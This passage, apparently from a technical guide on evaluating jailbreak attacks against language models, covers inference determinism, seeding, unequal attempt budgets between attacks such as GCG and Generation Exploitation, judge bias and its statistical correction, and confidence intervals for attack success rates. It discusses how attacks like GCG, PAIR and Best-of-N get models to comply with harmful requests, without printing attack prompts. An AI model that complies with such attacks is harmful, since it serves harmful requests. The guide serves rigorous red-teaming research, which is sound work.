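Some of these mismatches come from Gemma 3's sliding windows. FlashAttention 3 applies the window only if the longest text in the batch requires it, and it divides up the work differently when it does. One user's long request can therefore change the rounding in another user's short one. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so it's worth checking the list and then running a few comparisons on the team's own model.

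Most of these mismatches are too small to change a token. But the difference between prefill and decoding is another reason GCG's search and its final test can give different results, even without a prefix cache. GCG scores a candidate by processing the prompt and the desired opening of the response together in one pass, whereas in the final test the target model generates its response one token at a time.

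Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, to close these gaps. When it starts, it chooses one routine for each operation based on the model and the hardware, regardless of load. Before reusing a stored prefix, it checks that the tokens match exactly. The central rule is that every stored key and value must equal, bit for bit, what the model would calculate from scratch. A computer-checked proof shows that every processing step preserves this rule. A second proof shows that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch.

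Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but processed prompts more slowly, which would be a disadvantage in a search like GCG, which is almost entirely prompt processing. In a simulated workload of long conversations, it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

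The proofs assume that the GPU compiler works correctly, and they don't show that the model's answers are right. As Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that returned zero for every logit would also be deterministic.

### Smaller errors and extra checks

Another approach is to make the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Running the model entirely in FP32 does this, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before multiplying by it. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, or about a third more than BF16. The multiplications still run in FP32, so LayerCast probably doesn't save much time.

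With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of a reasoning model's responses to MATH500 differed between configurations, compared with more than 90% in BF16. The configurations included different GPU setups and batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that batch-invariant software doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU or with another version of PyTorch. LayerCast may therefore be the better choice for a team that wants others to reproduce its results on different machines.

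LLM-42 generates text with the ordinary fast routines, then checks it. The checking pass always has the same shape, so its rounding doesn't depend on the load. If a token fails the check, the system goes back to that point and continues from the verified text. MarginGate saves work by checking only the tokens where the top two logits are close. It also corrects the stored keys and values at those positions.

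The difficulty with selective checking is choosing how small a gap should trigger a check. The 4-bit model in *Same Request, Different Answer* gives a rough idea, although its changes came from reusing a prefix, not from batching. Checking every token with a gap below 1 would have covered 378 of 9,045 tokens, or about 4%, and caught 61 of the 65 changes. Catching all 65 would have required a threshold of 3 and checks on 11% of the tokens.

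### Why hosted models are harder to control

A team that runs the model itself can keep the model file, software version, GPU type, number format, batch size, cache settings and seeds the same across runs. If the deterministic mode doesn't support the model, the team can still follow SGLang's older recommendation to turn off the prefix cache and send one request at a time. SGLang's FAQ describes the results as "mostly deterministic".

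With a hosted model, the provider controls nearly all of this. Server load changes from minute to minute, two identical requests may go to different types of GPU, and the provider may reuse a cached prefix without telling the user. The provider may also replace the model with a new version under the same name, which can change refusals far more than rounding does.

Providers offer only limited help. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's documentation as of 2024, when users could set a seed and each response included a `system_fingerprint` identifier to help them notice changes on OpenAI's side. Even with both, OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. This may have changed, so a team should check its provider's current documentation and record the date.

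If the identifier changes halfway through a test, the team has a good reason to start again, but the server's load and cache may change even when the identifier stays the same.

If the team runs attack A on Monday and attack B on Friday, a model update on Wednesday affects only B. Alternating between the attacks gives some protection, because an update or a busy hour then affects both about equally. The team can also send a small set of fixed prompts at the beginning and end of the test. If many more of the responses change than usual, the provider may have updated the model.

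### Repeating a single draw

On a fully deterministic system, ten more runs of attack A with seed 0 would all give 62 successes, so their standard deviation would be zero. But the runs repeat a single draw, so they give no information about other seeds or other requests.

Deterministic inference also makes the effects of rounding depend on the setup instead of varying between runs. If refusing and complying are nearly tied, the result is always the same on a given system, even if it would be the opposite on another GPU.

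For many jailbreak tests, running extra seeds is a better use of computing time than making inference deterministic. With a slowdown of 34%, three deterministic runs take about as long as four ordinary ones. If nearly all the variation comes from the seeds, averaging three runs instead of four makes the standard error about 15% larger. But when an attack uses fixed prompts and greedy decoding, only rounding changes the responses between runs, so a single deterministic run gives the exact result for that setup.

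Determinism is most useful for finding out why a result changed. Kadadekar used it this way and found that 22 flips disappeared in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It can also isolate the effect of a defence. Suppose a team adds a filter that blocks some prompts before they reach the target model, and sends the same list of attack prompts with and without it. On a deterministic system with the same seeds, every prompt that passes the filter gets an identical response in both runs. If the judge is also deterministic, any change in a label must be due to the filter.

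### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model represents a distribution of possible responses, so deterministic inference, which shows only one of them, hides both the model's abilities and its risks. Beyer and colleagues raised a similar objection to greedy tests. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response but the greedy response is a refusal, a greedy test never finds the problem, while 16 sampled responses have a 15% chance of including a harmful one.

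One study measured attack success rates for seven models, first with one greedy response per prompt and then with eight sampled responses, counting an attack as successful if any of the eight succeeded. The rate rose from 60% to 75% for the small model Phi-2, from 6% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. The study concludes that greedy decoding misses the largest share of risk in the models that look safest under it.

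There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The table's caption refers to "our simulations", so it isn't clear that the figures are measurements of real models. In all seven rows, the rate for eight samples is exactly the greedy rate plus the share of prompts that looked safe under greedy decoding but produced a harmful sample. This would mean that every, or nearly every, prompt that failed under greedy decoding also failed at least once in eight samples. The increase over the greedy rate is between 25 and 27 percentage points for five of the seven models, so the hidden share is larger for the safer-looking models mostly because Joshi and colleagues divide a similar increase by a smaller total.

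The comparison also switches both from greedy decoding to sampling and from one response to eight, so some of the increase would come from having more attempts. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk of a single response. If a model complies with a prompt 60% of the time when sampled, and its greedy response is to comply, the greedy test records a success every time.

But the paper's main problem is that it tests greedy decoding and treats this as equivalent to deterministic inference. Deterministic software can also sample. The example in vLLM's documentation uses a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, and SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request. A team can keep the arithmetic fixed, collect 50 responses with 50 different seeds to estimate how often the model complies, and later reproduce any response exactly.

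Joshi and colleagues distinguish sampling from rounding and accept that determinism is useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits, so the disagreement is smaller than their paper's title suggests. Their argument is a good reason not to judge a model's safety from one greedy response, but it doesn't justify leaving rounding uncontrolled.

They also propose a more practical goal for published results, which they call distributional reproducibility. Success rates should be similar between runs, even if individual responses differ. Another team with different GPUs can check this, though it may never reproduce every response word for word.

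### Giving two attacks the same seed

Even on a deterministic system, running attacks A and B with the same seed, such as seed 0, rarely gives them the same luck for long, so chance usually doesn't cancel out of the comparison.

A shared seed does help in some cases. Suppose one model has a 73% chance of opening its response with "I" and another has a 60% chance, and both otherwise open with "Sure". The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "I" if the number is below the model's probability. If both models use the same number, they choose different tokens only when it falls between 0.60 and 0.73, which happens 13% of the time. With separate numbers, they would differ 45% of the time.

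But once one response begins with "I" and the other with "Sure", the next random number applies to two different texts with different likely continuations. When there are more than two candidate tokens, a shared number can also select different tokens even if their relative probabilities are the same in both models. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45% in one model, and 20%, 40% and 40% in the other. If the software assigns each token a section of the range from 0 to 1 in that order, a draw of 0.58 selects the third token in the first model and the second in the other.

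Attack searches have even less in common. GCG uses random numbers to choose which strings to test, while PAIR uses them to choose words, so giving both seed 0 doesn't match any of their random choices. Even two versions of GCG will test different strings once their searches diverge. If the software draws random numbers for all requests from one generator, a single extra token in one response can change the numbers used for every later response. Giving each request its own seed prevents only this last problem.

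The effect on the comparison depends on how closely the two results move together. If $A$ and $B$ are the two success rates on a fixed set of requests, the variance of their difference over repeated runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

A shared seed reduces the variance of the difference between A and B only if their covariance is positive, meaning that seeds that give A a better result also tend to give B a better result. If both attacks vary equally, their results would need a correlation of 0.75 to halve the standard deviation of the difference. There is little reason to expect a correlation far from zero between two different attacks.

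The filter is an exception because the model and the prompts are the same with and without it. But if the attack searches for new prompts when one is blocked, the two searches diverge at the first blocked prompt, and the shared seed soon stops helping. A team that wants to rely on shared seeds can run both systems with several seeds and check whether the two systems' results are correlated across seeds.

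## Are the two success rates measuring the same thing?

Suppose the team repeats attacks A and B with hundreds of seeds on thousands of requests, and A stays 8 points ahead. Luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but A still may not be the better attack. The team may have given A more attempts, or the judge may make more mistakes in A's favour, and repeating the test would not reveal either problem.

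Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Each measured rate should estimate an underlying quantity, called its estimand. For an attack, this could be the chance that a single response to a randomly chosen harmful request is harmful. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are comparable. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

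They compare this to a medical trial that measures two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. The new drug would look better even if both worked equally well, and adding patients would only make the false result more statistically significant.

### One response against 392

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on an attack called Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings for sampling the response. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for GCG. With 100 requests per attack, chance could not plausibly explain a 58-point gap.

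The two rates count different things. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 search steps per request and collected one response to the final prompt. For their own attack, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge to label. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gives only a slightly lower rate than having the judge check every response, so the attack's rate of 0.89 is roughly the share of requests with at least one success in 392 attempts.

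The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. Let $p$ be the per-prompt success probability. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 392$, this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. The same request would almost always count as a failure for GCG and as a success for Generation Exploitation. Even a request that succeeds only once in 550 attempts would have about a 50% chance of counting as a success. (In the real experiment $p$ would differ between the 49 settings, but the effect is similar.)

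Generation Exploitation may still be the stronger attack, but these two numbers don't show that. A fairer test would be to try 392 of the 500 prompts from GCG's search and count a success if any of them worked.

### Do the settings matter, or only the attempts?

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as sampling became more random.

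Suppose that under a cautious setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. Both rates are then 20%. Under a more random setting, the same 20 requests succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 succeed 10% of the time. A single round of responses still gives 12 + 8 = 20 successes on average, but after 49 rounds, more than 99 of the requests on average have succeeded at least once. The model is no more likely to comply overall, but it sometimes complies with requests it always refused under the cautious setting.

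For the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat, however, the success rate for a single response rose more clearly with temperature.

The results suggest comparing any attack that gets many attempts with a simple baseline, the plain request sent equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks. With 50 responses per request at temperature 2.0, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the comparison, which also counted a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, the best jailbreak had a success rate of 88% and most of the others were below 60%.

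They caution that the 83% and 88% success rates are not directly comparable because the judges differed, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Some of the 83% may also be judge errors, since high temperatures can produce incoherent text that some judges misclassify as compliance. A team using this baseline should run it with its own judge and number of attempts.

Some of the requests are also not clearly harmful. One of the 160 asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two would be acceptable. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

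### Different rates with the same name

Papers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities:

| Counting rule | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| Single response | How often one attempt succeeds |
| Any of $k$ responses | How often at least one of $k$ responses to the same prompt succeeds |
| Any of several prompts | How often at least one version of the request succeeds |
| Best single template | The success rate of whichever template works on the most requests |

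A metric's name may not tell readers which rule a paper used. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one paper uses "Top-1" for the third rule in this table and another uses it for the fourth.

Choosing the best template also inflates its measured success rate if the team chooses and tests it on the same requests. Suppose 20 templates all have a true success rate of 30%, and their results on 100 requests are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 39% on average, by luck. On new requests, its rate would fall back to about 30%.

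Giving both attacks the same number of responses makes their success rates more comparable, but it doesn't equalize the resources they use. GCG does a lot of computing before it submits a prompt, while repeated sampling does almost none. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing attacks on the other. The toolkit in *AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and arithmetic operations, and totals them separately for searching and sampling. Which budget to fix depends on the attacker. A commercial service might notice thousands of similar queries, while someone attacking a model on their own computer would care more about time.

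### The same attack with different code

Two teams can use the same attack, model, requests and counting rule and still get very different results. The tests of GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Beyer and colleagues, three of which came up earlier, show how large the differences can be. They used 100 HarmBench requests and counted a request as a success if any prompt during the search worked:

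| Prompt template | Filter for disallowed tokens | Number format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | BF16 | 85% |
| Meta's | From a popular GCG program | BF16 | 78% |
| Meta's | Also allows unusual characters | BF16 | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 47% |

The smaller differences could be luck, but the 30-point drop without a system message is much too large for that.

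A system message contains instructions that come before the user's request. Removing it changes the input to the model, so 77% and 47% are success rates for two different systems that share the same weights. Either could be the right number, depending on how people use the model. Comparing one team's 77% with another team's 47% would not meet the condition of comparable estimands.

Some other differences are bugs. Llama 2 begins each response with a whitespace token that is invisible in the text. If the attack's code leaves this token out of the opening that GCG tries to produce, GCG wastes effort on making the model skip it. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 91% of requests when the code handled the token correctly and on 63% when it did not.

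*AdversariaLLM* reports a gain of up to 28% from fixing this and other tokenization errors while keeping the weights, requests and attack the same. The same research group produced both results with GCG and Llama 2 7B, so this probably isn't independent confirmation.

Bugs can also make an attack look too strong. GCG edits tokens directly, but a real user types text, which the software then splits into tokens. The software may merge the end of the attack string with the text that follows, so some token sequences from the search are impossible to type. In a check of 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs, the filter in *AdversariaLLM* caught 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters. At least one occurred in 94% of the runs. If the final prompt is one of them, the test can record a success that no ordinary user could reproduce.

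More runs don't remove any of these errors, because the same error affects every run. Suppose a whitespace bug lowers attack B's measured success rate by 28 points and doesn't affect attack A. If the gap between single runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search, averaging ten runs of each attack reduces that to about 1.3. The average gap is still wrong by 28 points, so the team becomes more confident in a wrong conclusion.

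### When the judge treats two models differently

The judge is the other main source of fixed error. Recall the formula for the rate that a test reports on average, where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the judge flags:

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The first term covers the harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still favour one of them. Both models in their example give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For 100 responses per model, the numbers work out as follows:

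| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct labels | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Measured ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 responses per model, a gap of this size would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. A significance test would correctly show that the judge flags model Y more often, but that doesn't mean model Y is more vulnerable, and in this example it isn't.

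Something similar seems to have happened in a comparison that OpenAI published of its o1 model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the chart that, according to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude to 247. If the models were equally safe, a gap this large would occur only about four times in 1,000. But OpenAI also had people check the responses, and they rated 92% of o1's and 90% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge had underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 points and o1's by less than 5. (OpenAI had larger internal tests as well, and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall conclusion.)

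The same problem affects comparisons of attacks. These are average success rates from the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, over three target models and 50 requests:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| DeepInception | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62% | 7% | 53% |

PAIR is the best of these four attacks according to the classifier and the worst according to the language model. If one judge were just stricter, all the rates would move in the same direction. Part of the disagreement may come from how the test chose which response to give the classifier when an attack produced several. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which ranking is more accurate.

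Beyer and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in a much larger set of 5.3 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. The judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, consistently gave lower rates than HarmBench's classifier, as expected from its stricter definition of success. But the size of the gap depended on the attack and the model, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks.

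### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from 100 HarmBench requests, four target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five attacks: repeated plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, Best-of-N and PAIR. The StrongREJECT judge screened all the responses, and people labeled only those it rated harmful. The labels ranged from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labelers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

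The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right only slightly more often than chance. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Neither averaging the scores of several judges nor changing the cutoff solved the problem.

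The result is less bad than the paper's title suggests, because the screening removed nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals, and kept harmless responses only if one judge had already wrongly marked them harmful. A judge could be right about 95% of all responses and still do little better than chance on these. This may be why Chao and colleagues found much higher agreement with human experts, up to 90.7%. The difficult cases still matter a great deal for ASR, especially if an attack collects thousands of responses and needs only one that the judge accepts.

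The labels are better evidence about the StrongREJECT judge, because it had flagged all of these responses. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful (22%). The paper gives this share as 78%, but it appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. It also says that the number of responses falls with each step up the scale, which would be impossible if 78% were rated 3 or more. The 22% is an average over attacks and models with different numbers of labels, so the share for any particular attack or model may differ.

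*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for these false positives by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

This correction may be too severe for an attack with many attempts. If the judge's precision is 20% and it flags ten responses to one request, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, provided the errors are independent. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. But the errors may not be independent, since a judge that misinterprets a request could make the same mistake on every response.

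### Correcting the rate with a labeled sample

Multiplying by precision also ignores the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it can only lower the rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this correction for a classifier that flagged too many responses as harmful, where it reduced the ASR by about 16%. The language model judges in that study mostly missed harmful responses instead, and the paper acknowledges that the correction doesn't help with that error.

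A better method is to solve the formula for the expected ASR for $\alpha$:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting for errors in medical screening tests. The team labels a sample of responses by hand, estimates TPR and FPR from it, and puts those estimates into the formula.

*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a study of attacks on a model that accepts speech, gives a worked example. The judge flagged 76.7% of 520 responses. An annotator labeled 120 responses and considered 99 of them harmful, of which the judge had missed 13. It had also flagged 2 of the 21 harmless ones. The corrected rate is

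$$\frac{0.767-0.095}{0.869-0.095}\approx 0.87$$

Here the correction raises the rate by 10 points. Multiplying by precision would have lowered it to 75%, even though the annotator considered 82.5% of the labeled sample harmful.

The labeled sample adds uncertainty too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty from both the test responses and the labeled sample. For the speech example, that interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.97. The study itself gives a narrower range, 0.83 to 0.95, which covers only the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

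Another method is prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. In the speech example, humans labeled 82.5% of the sample as harmful and the judge flagged 73.3%, so the correction is 9.2 points and the corrected rate is about 86%. Lee and colleagues note that this method can give more precise results but becomes biased if the mix of harmful and harmless responses in the labeled sample differs from that in the test. The Rogan–Gladen estimator still works with a different mix, provided that TPR and FPR stay the same. Either method should work if the team labels a random sample of its own test responses.

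To compare two attacks, the team needs a labeled sample from each. In the earlier example, two equally strong attacks scored 62 and 54 because the judge wrongly flagged 34% of A's harmless responses and 18% of B's. With each attack's own error rates, the formula gives the true rate of 50% for both. With the average false positive rate of 26% for both, it gives 56% for A and 44% for B, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 12.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this risk when several models share one labeled sample, and notes that small samples can make the corrected rates unstable.

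Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That is enough to reveal a serious problem with the judge, but not to settle a close comparison. If the team labelled 100 responses from each attack, half of them harmful, the uncertainty in TPR and FPR alone would give the corrected gap a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, slightly more than the 8-point gap the team wanted to explain.

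Judge errors don't always change the conclusion. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labeled 250 responses from four test conditions, with extra labels near the judge's cutoff, where mistakes are most likely. The person agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Using the human labels instead would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, depending on the condition, without reversing any of the main results. But those two shifts are 10.6 points apart, so they could have reversed an 8-point gap between the same two conditions.

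All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people make mistakes too, the estimated error rates measure how often the judge disagrees with the labelers, not how often it is wrong. Labelers who know which attack produced a response might also judge one attack more generously than another. The speech study avoided this by hiding the test condition from its annotator.

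## How uncertain is a single success rate?

If attack A succeeds on 62 of 100 requests, its true success rate on requests of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 71%. This range takes the counting rule and the judge's labels as given, and covers only chance variation in which requests are on the list and how each attempt turned out. The range should be wider if some requests resemble each other, and repeating the same 100 requests often narrows it less than expected.

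### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, if a team could repeat the whole test many times with new requests and new seeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate it for tests of language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. With $n$ independent requests, one attempt at each and a measured rate of $\hat p$, the standard error is

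$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For attack A this is $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, because a normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. This gives 52.5% to 71.5% for attack A and 44.2% to 63.8% for attack B. (The overlap doesn't settle whether the attacks differ, which needs a separate calculation.)

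The 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate, not the probability that this particular interval does. If 1,000 teams each drew their own 100 requests and calculated an interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate. A 95% Bayesian credible interval is more intuitive because the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it, but that probability depends on a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible rate was before the test.

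### When the normal interval fails

Suppose an attack succeeds on 0 of 40 requests. The formula gives a standard error of zero, so the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 40 failures don't prove that the attack never works. With two successes, the interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%. The lower limit is negative whenever a test has one to three successes, whether it has 40 requests or 500.

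Three other methods avoid both problems:

- The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. It calculates the standard error from the possible rate instead of the measured one, so the error doesn't vanish when there are no successes.
- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. For 0 of 40, that means solving $(1-p)^{40}=0.025$, which gives 8.8%. The lower limit works the same way in the other direction.
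- The Bayesian beta interval usually starts from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It updates this prior with the results and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

The table compares all four, in percent:

| Method | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 62 of 100 | 75 of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 52.5 to 71.5 | 42.0 to 58.0 |
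| Wilson | 0 to 8.8 | 1.4 to 16.5 | 52.2 to 70.9 | 42.1 to 57.9 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 16.9 | 51.7 to 71.5 | 41.7 to 58.3 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1 to 8.6 | 1.5 to 16.5 | 52.2 to 70.9 | 42.1 to 57.9 |

The choice of interval matters a lot when a defence seems to block nearly everything, though it makes little difference for a result like 62 of 100. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

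To show how imprecise typical tests are, Beyer and colleagues use an example of 75 successes in 150 requests, for which they give a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Commonly used sets have 100 to 500 harmful requests. When the success rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points with 100 requests and 4 with 500. A margin of 5 points takes about 385 independent requests.

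The paper describes its interval as the Clopper–Pearson interval that follows from a uniform prior, but these are two different intervals. The reported limits are the Clopper–Pearson ones, and a uniform prior gives 0.421 to 0.579.

Both methods use the beta distribution. With $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the uniform prior leads to Beta($s+1$, $n-s+1$), which is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit comes from Beta($s$, $n-s+1$), which adds only the failure, and the upper limit comes from Beta($s+1$, $n-s$), which adds only the success. The Clopper–Pearson interval therefore extends slightly further at both ends, though the difference is too small to affect the argument here. The two intervals also differ in meaning. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, while the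 credible interval's 95% probability holds only if one accepts the prior.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on 80,000 simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the justification for the normal interval. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

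The 92.5% is an average over all possible true rates, and coverage is lower when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. If the true rate is 2%, about 13% of tests with 100 requests will have no successes, and the normal interval misses the true rate in all of them. Its coverage is then 87%, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as those based on the normal approximation. The Wilson interval needs no prior and is just as easy to calculate, so it is a sensible default for a single rate with one attempt per request.

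### What repeated attempts can and cannot do

A team can also make several attempts at each request and average the results. How much this helps depends on the per-prompt success probabilities.

Let $p_i$ be the success probability for request $i$, and suppose the team makes $K$ independent attempts at it. One attempt has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the average of $K$ attempts varies around $p_i$ with a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The requests also differ from each other, which adds the variance of $p_i$ itself. With $n$ independent requests, the variance of the overall rate is

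$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{E\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right]$$

$K$ divides only the second term, so more attempts have no effect on the first.

Suppose the test has 100 requests from a population in which half have a success probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9. The average is 0.5, and every request is 0.4 away from it, so $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.16. For both kinds of request, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.09. With one attempt each, the standard error is

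$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.09}{100}}=0.050$$

With ten attempts per request, 0.09 becomes 0.009 and the standard error falls to 0.041. With unlimited attempts, the standard error would still be 0.040. The team would then know every $p_i$ exactly, but rerunning the same 100 requests can't correct for a sample that happens to include 55 easy ones instead of 50.

Ten attempts at each of 100 requests produce 1,000 responses. If the team instead made one attempt at each of 1,000 different requests, the standard error would be 0.016.

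Repeats help more when the outcomes are less predictable. Miller works through a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. These are the standard errors for 100 requests in three cases with the same average rate:

| Success probabilities | $K=1$ | $K=10$ | Unlimited attempts |
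|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| All 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0 |

The first column is the same in every row because, with one attempt per request, the two terms always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The ordinary formula for one attempt therefore includes the variation due to random seeds, as long as each request has its own random draws.

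Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attacks indicate that the first row is more realistic for Vicuna-7B. The correlation φ between two independent runs estimates the share of the single-run variance that comes from differences between requests. That share is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, in the first row, and φ averaged 0.62 for their genetic search on Vicuna-7B. With 100 requests, the standard error of that attack's success rate would be 4.4 points for one run and 3.8 for the average of three, and more runs could never reduce it below 3.5. On Llama-2-7B, where φ was only 0.30, three runs would reduce the standard error from 3.5 to 2.6 points.

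Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the second term, because this can turn that variance into variance in $p_i$. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1, and greedy decoding turns every probability above 0.5 into 1 and every other into 0, then $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for a single attempt stays the same, but further attempts no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also change the average rate. For probabilities spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it raises the average from 67% to 75%.

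### Requests that are not independent

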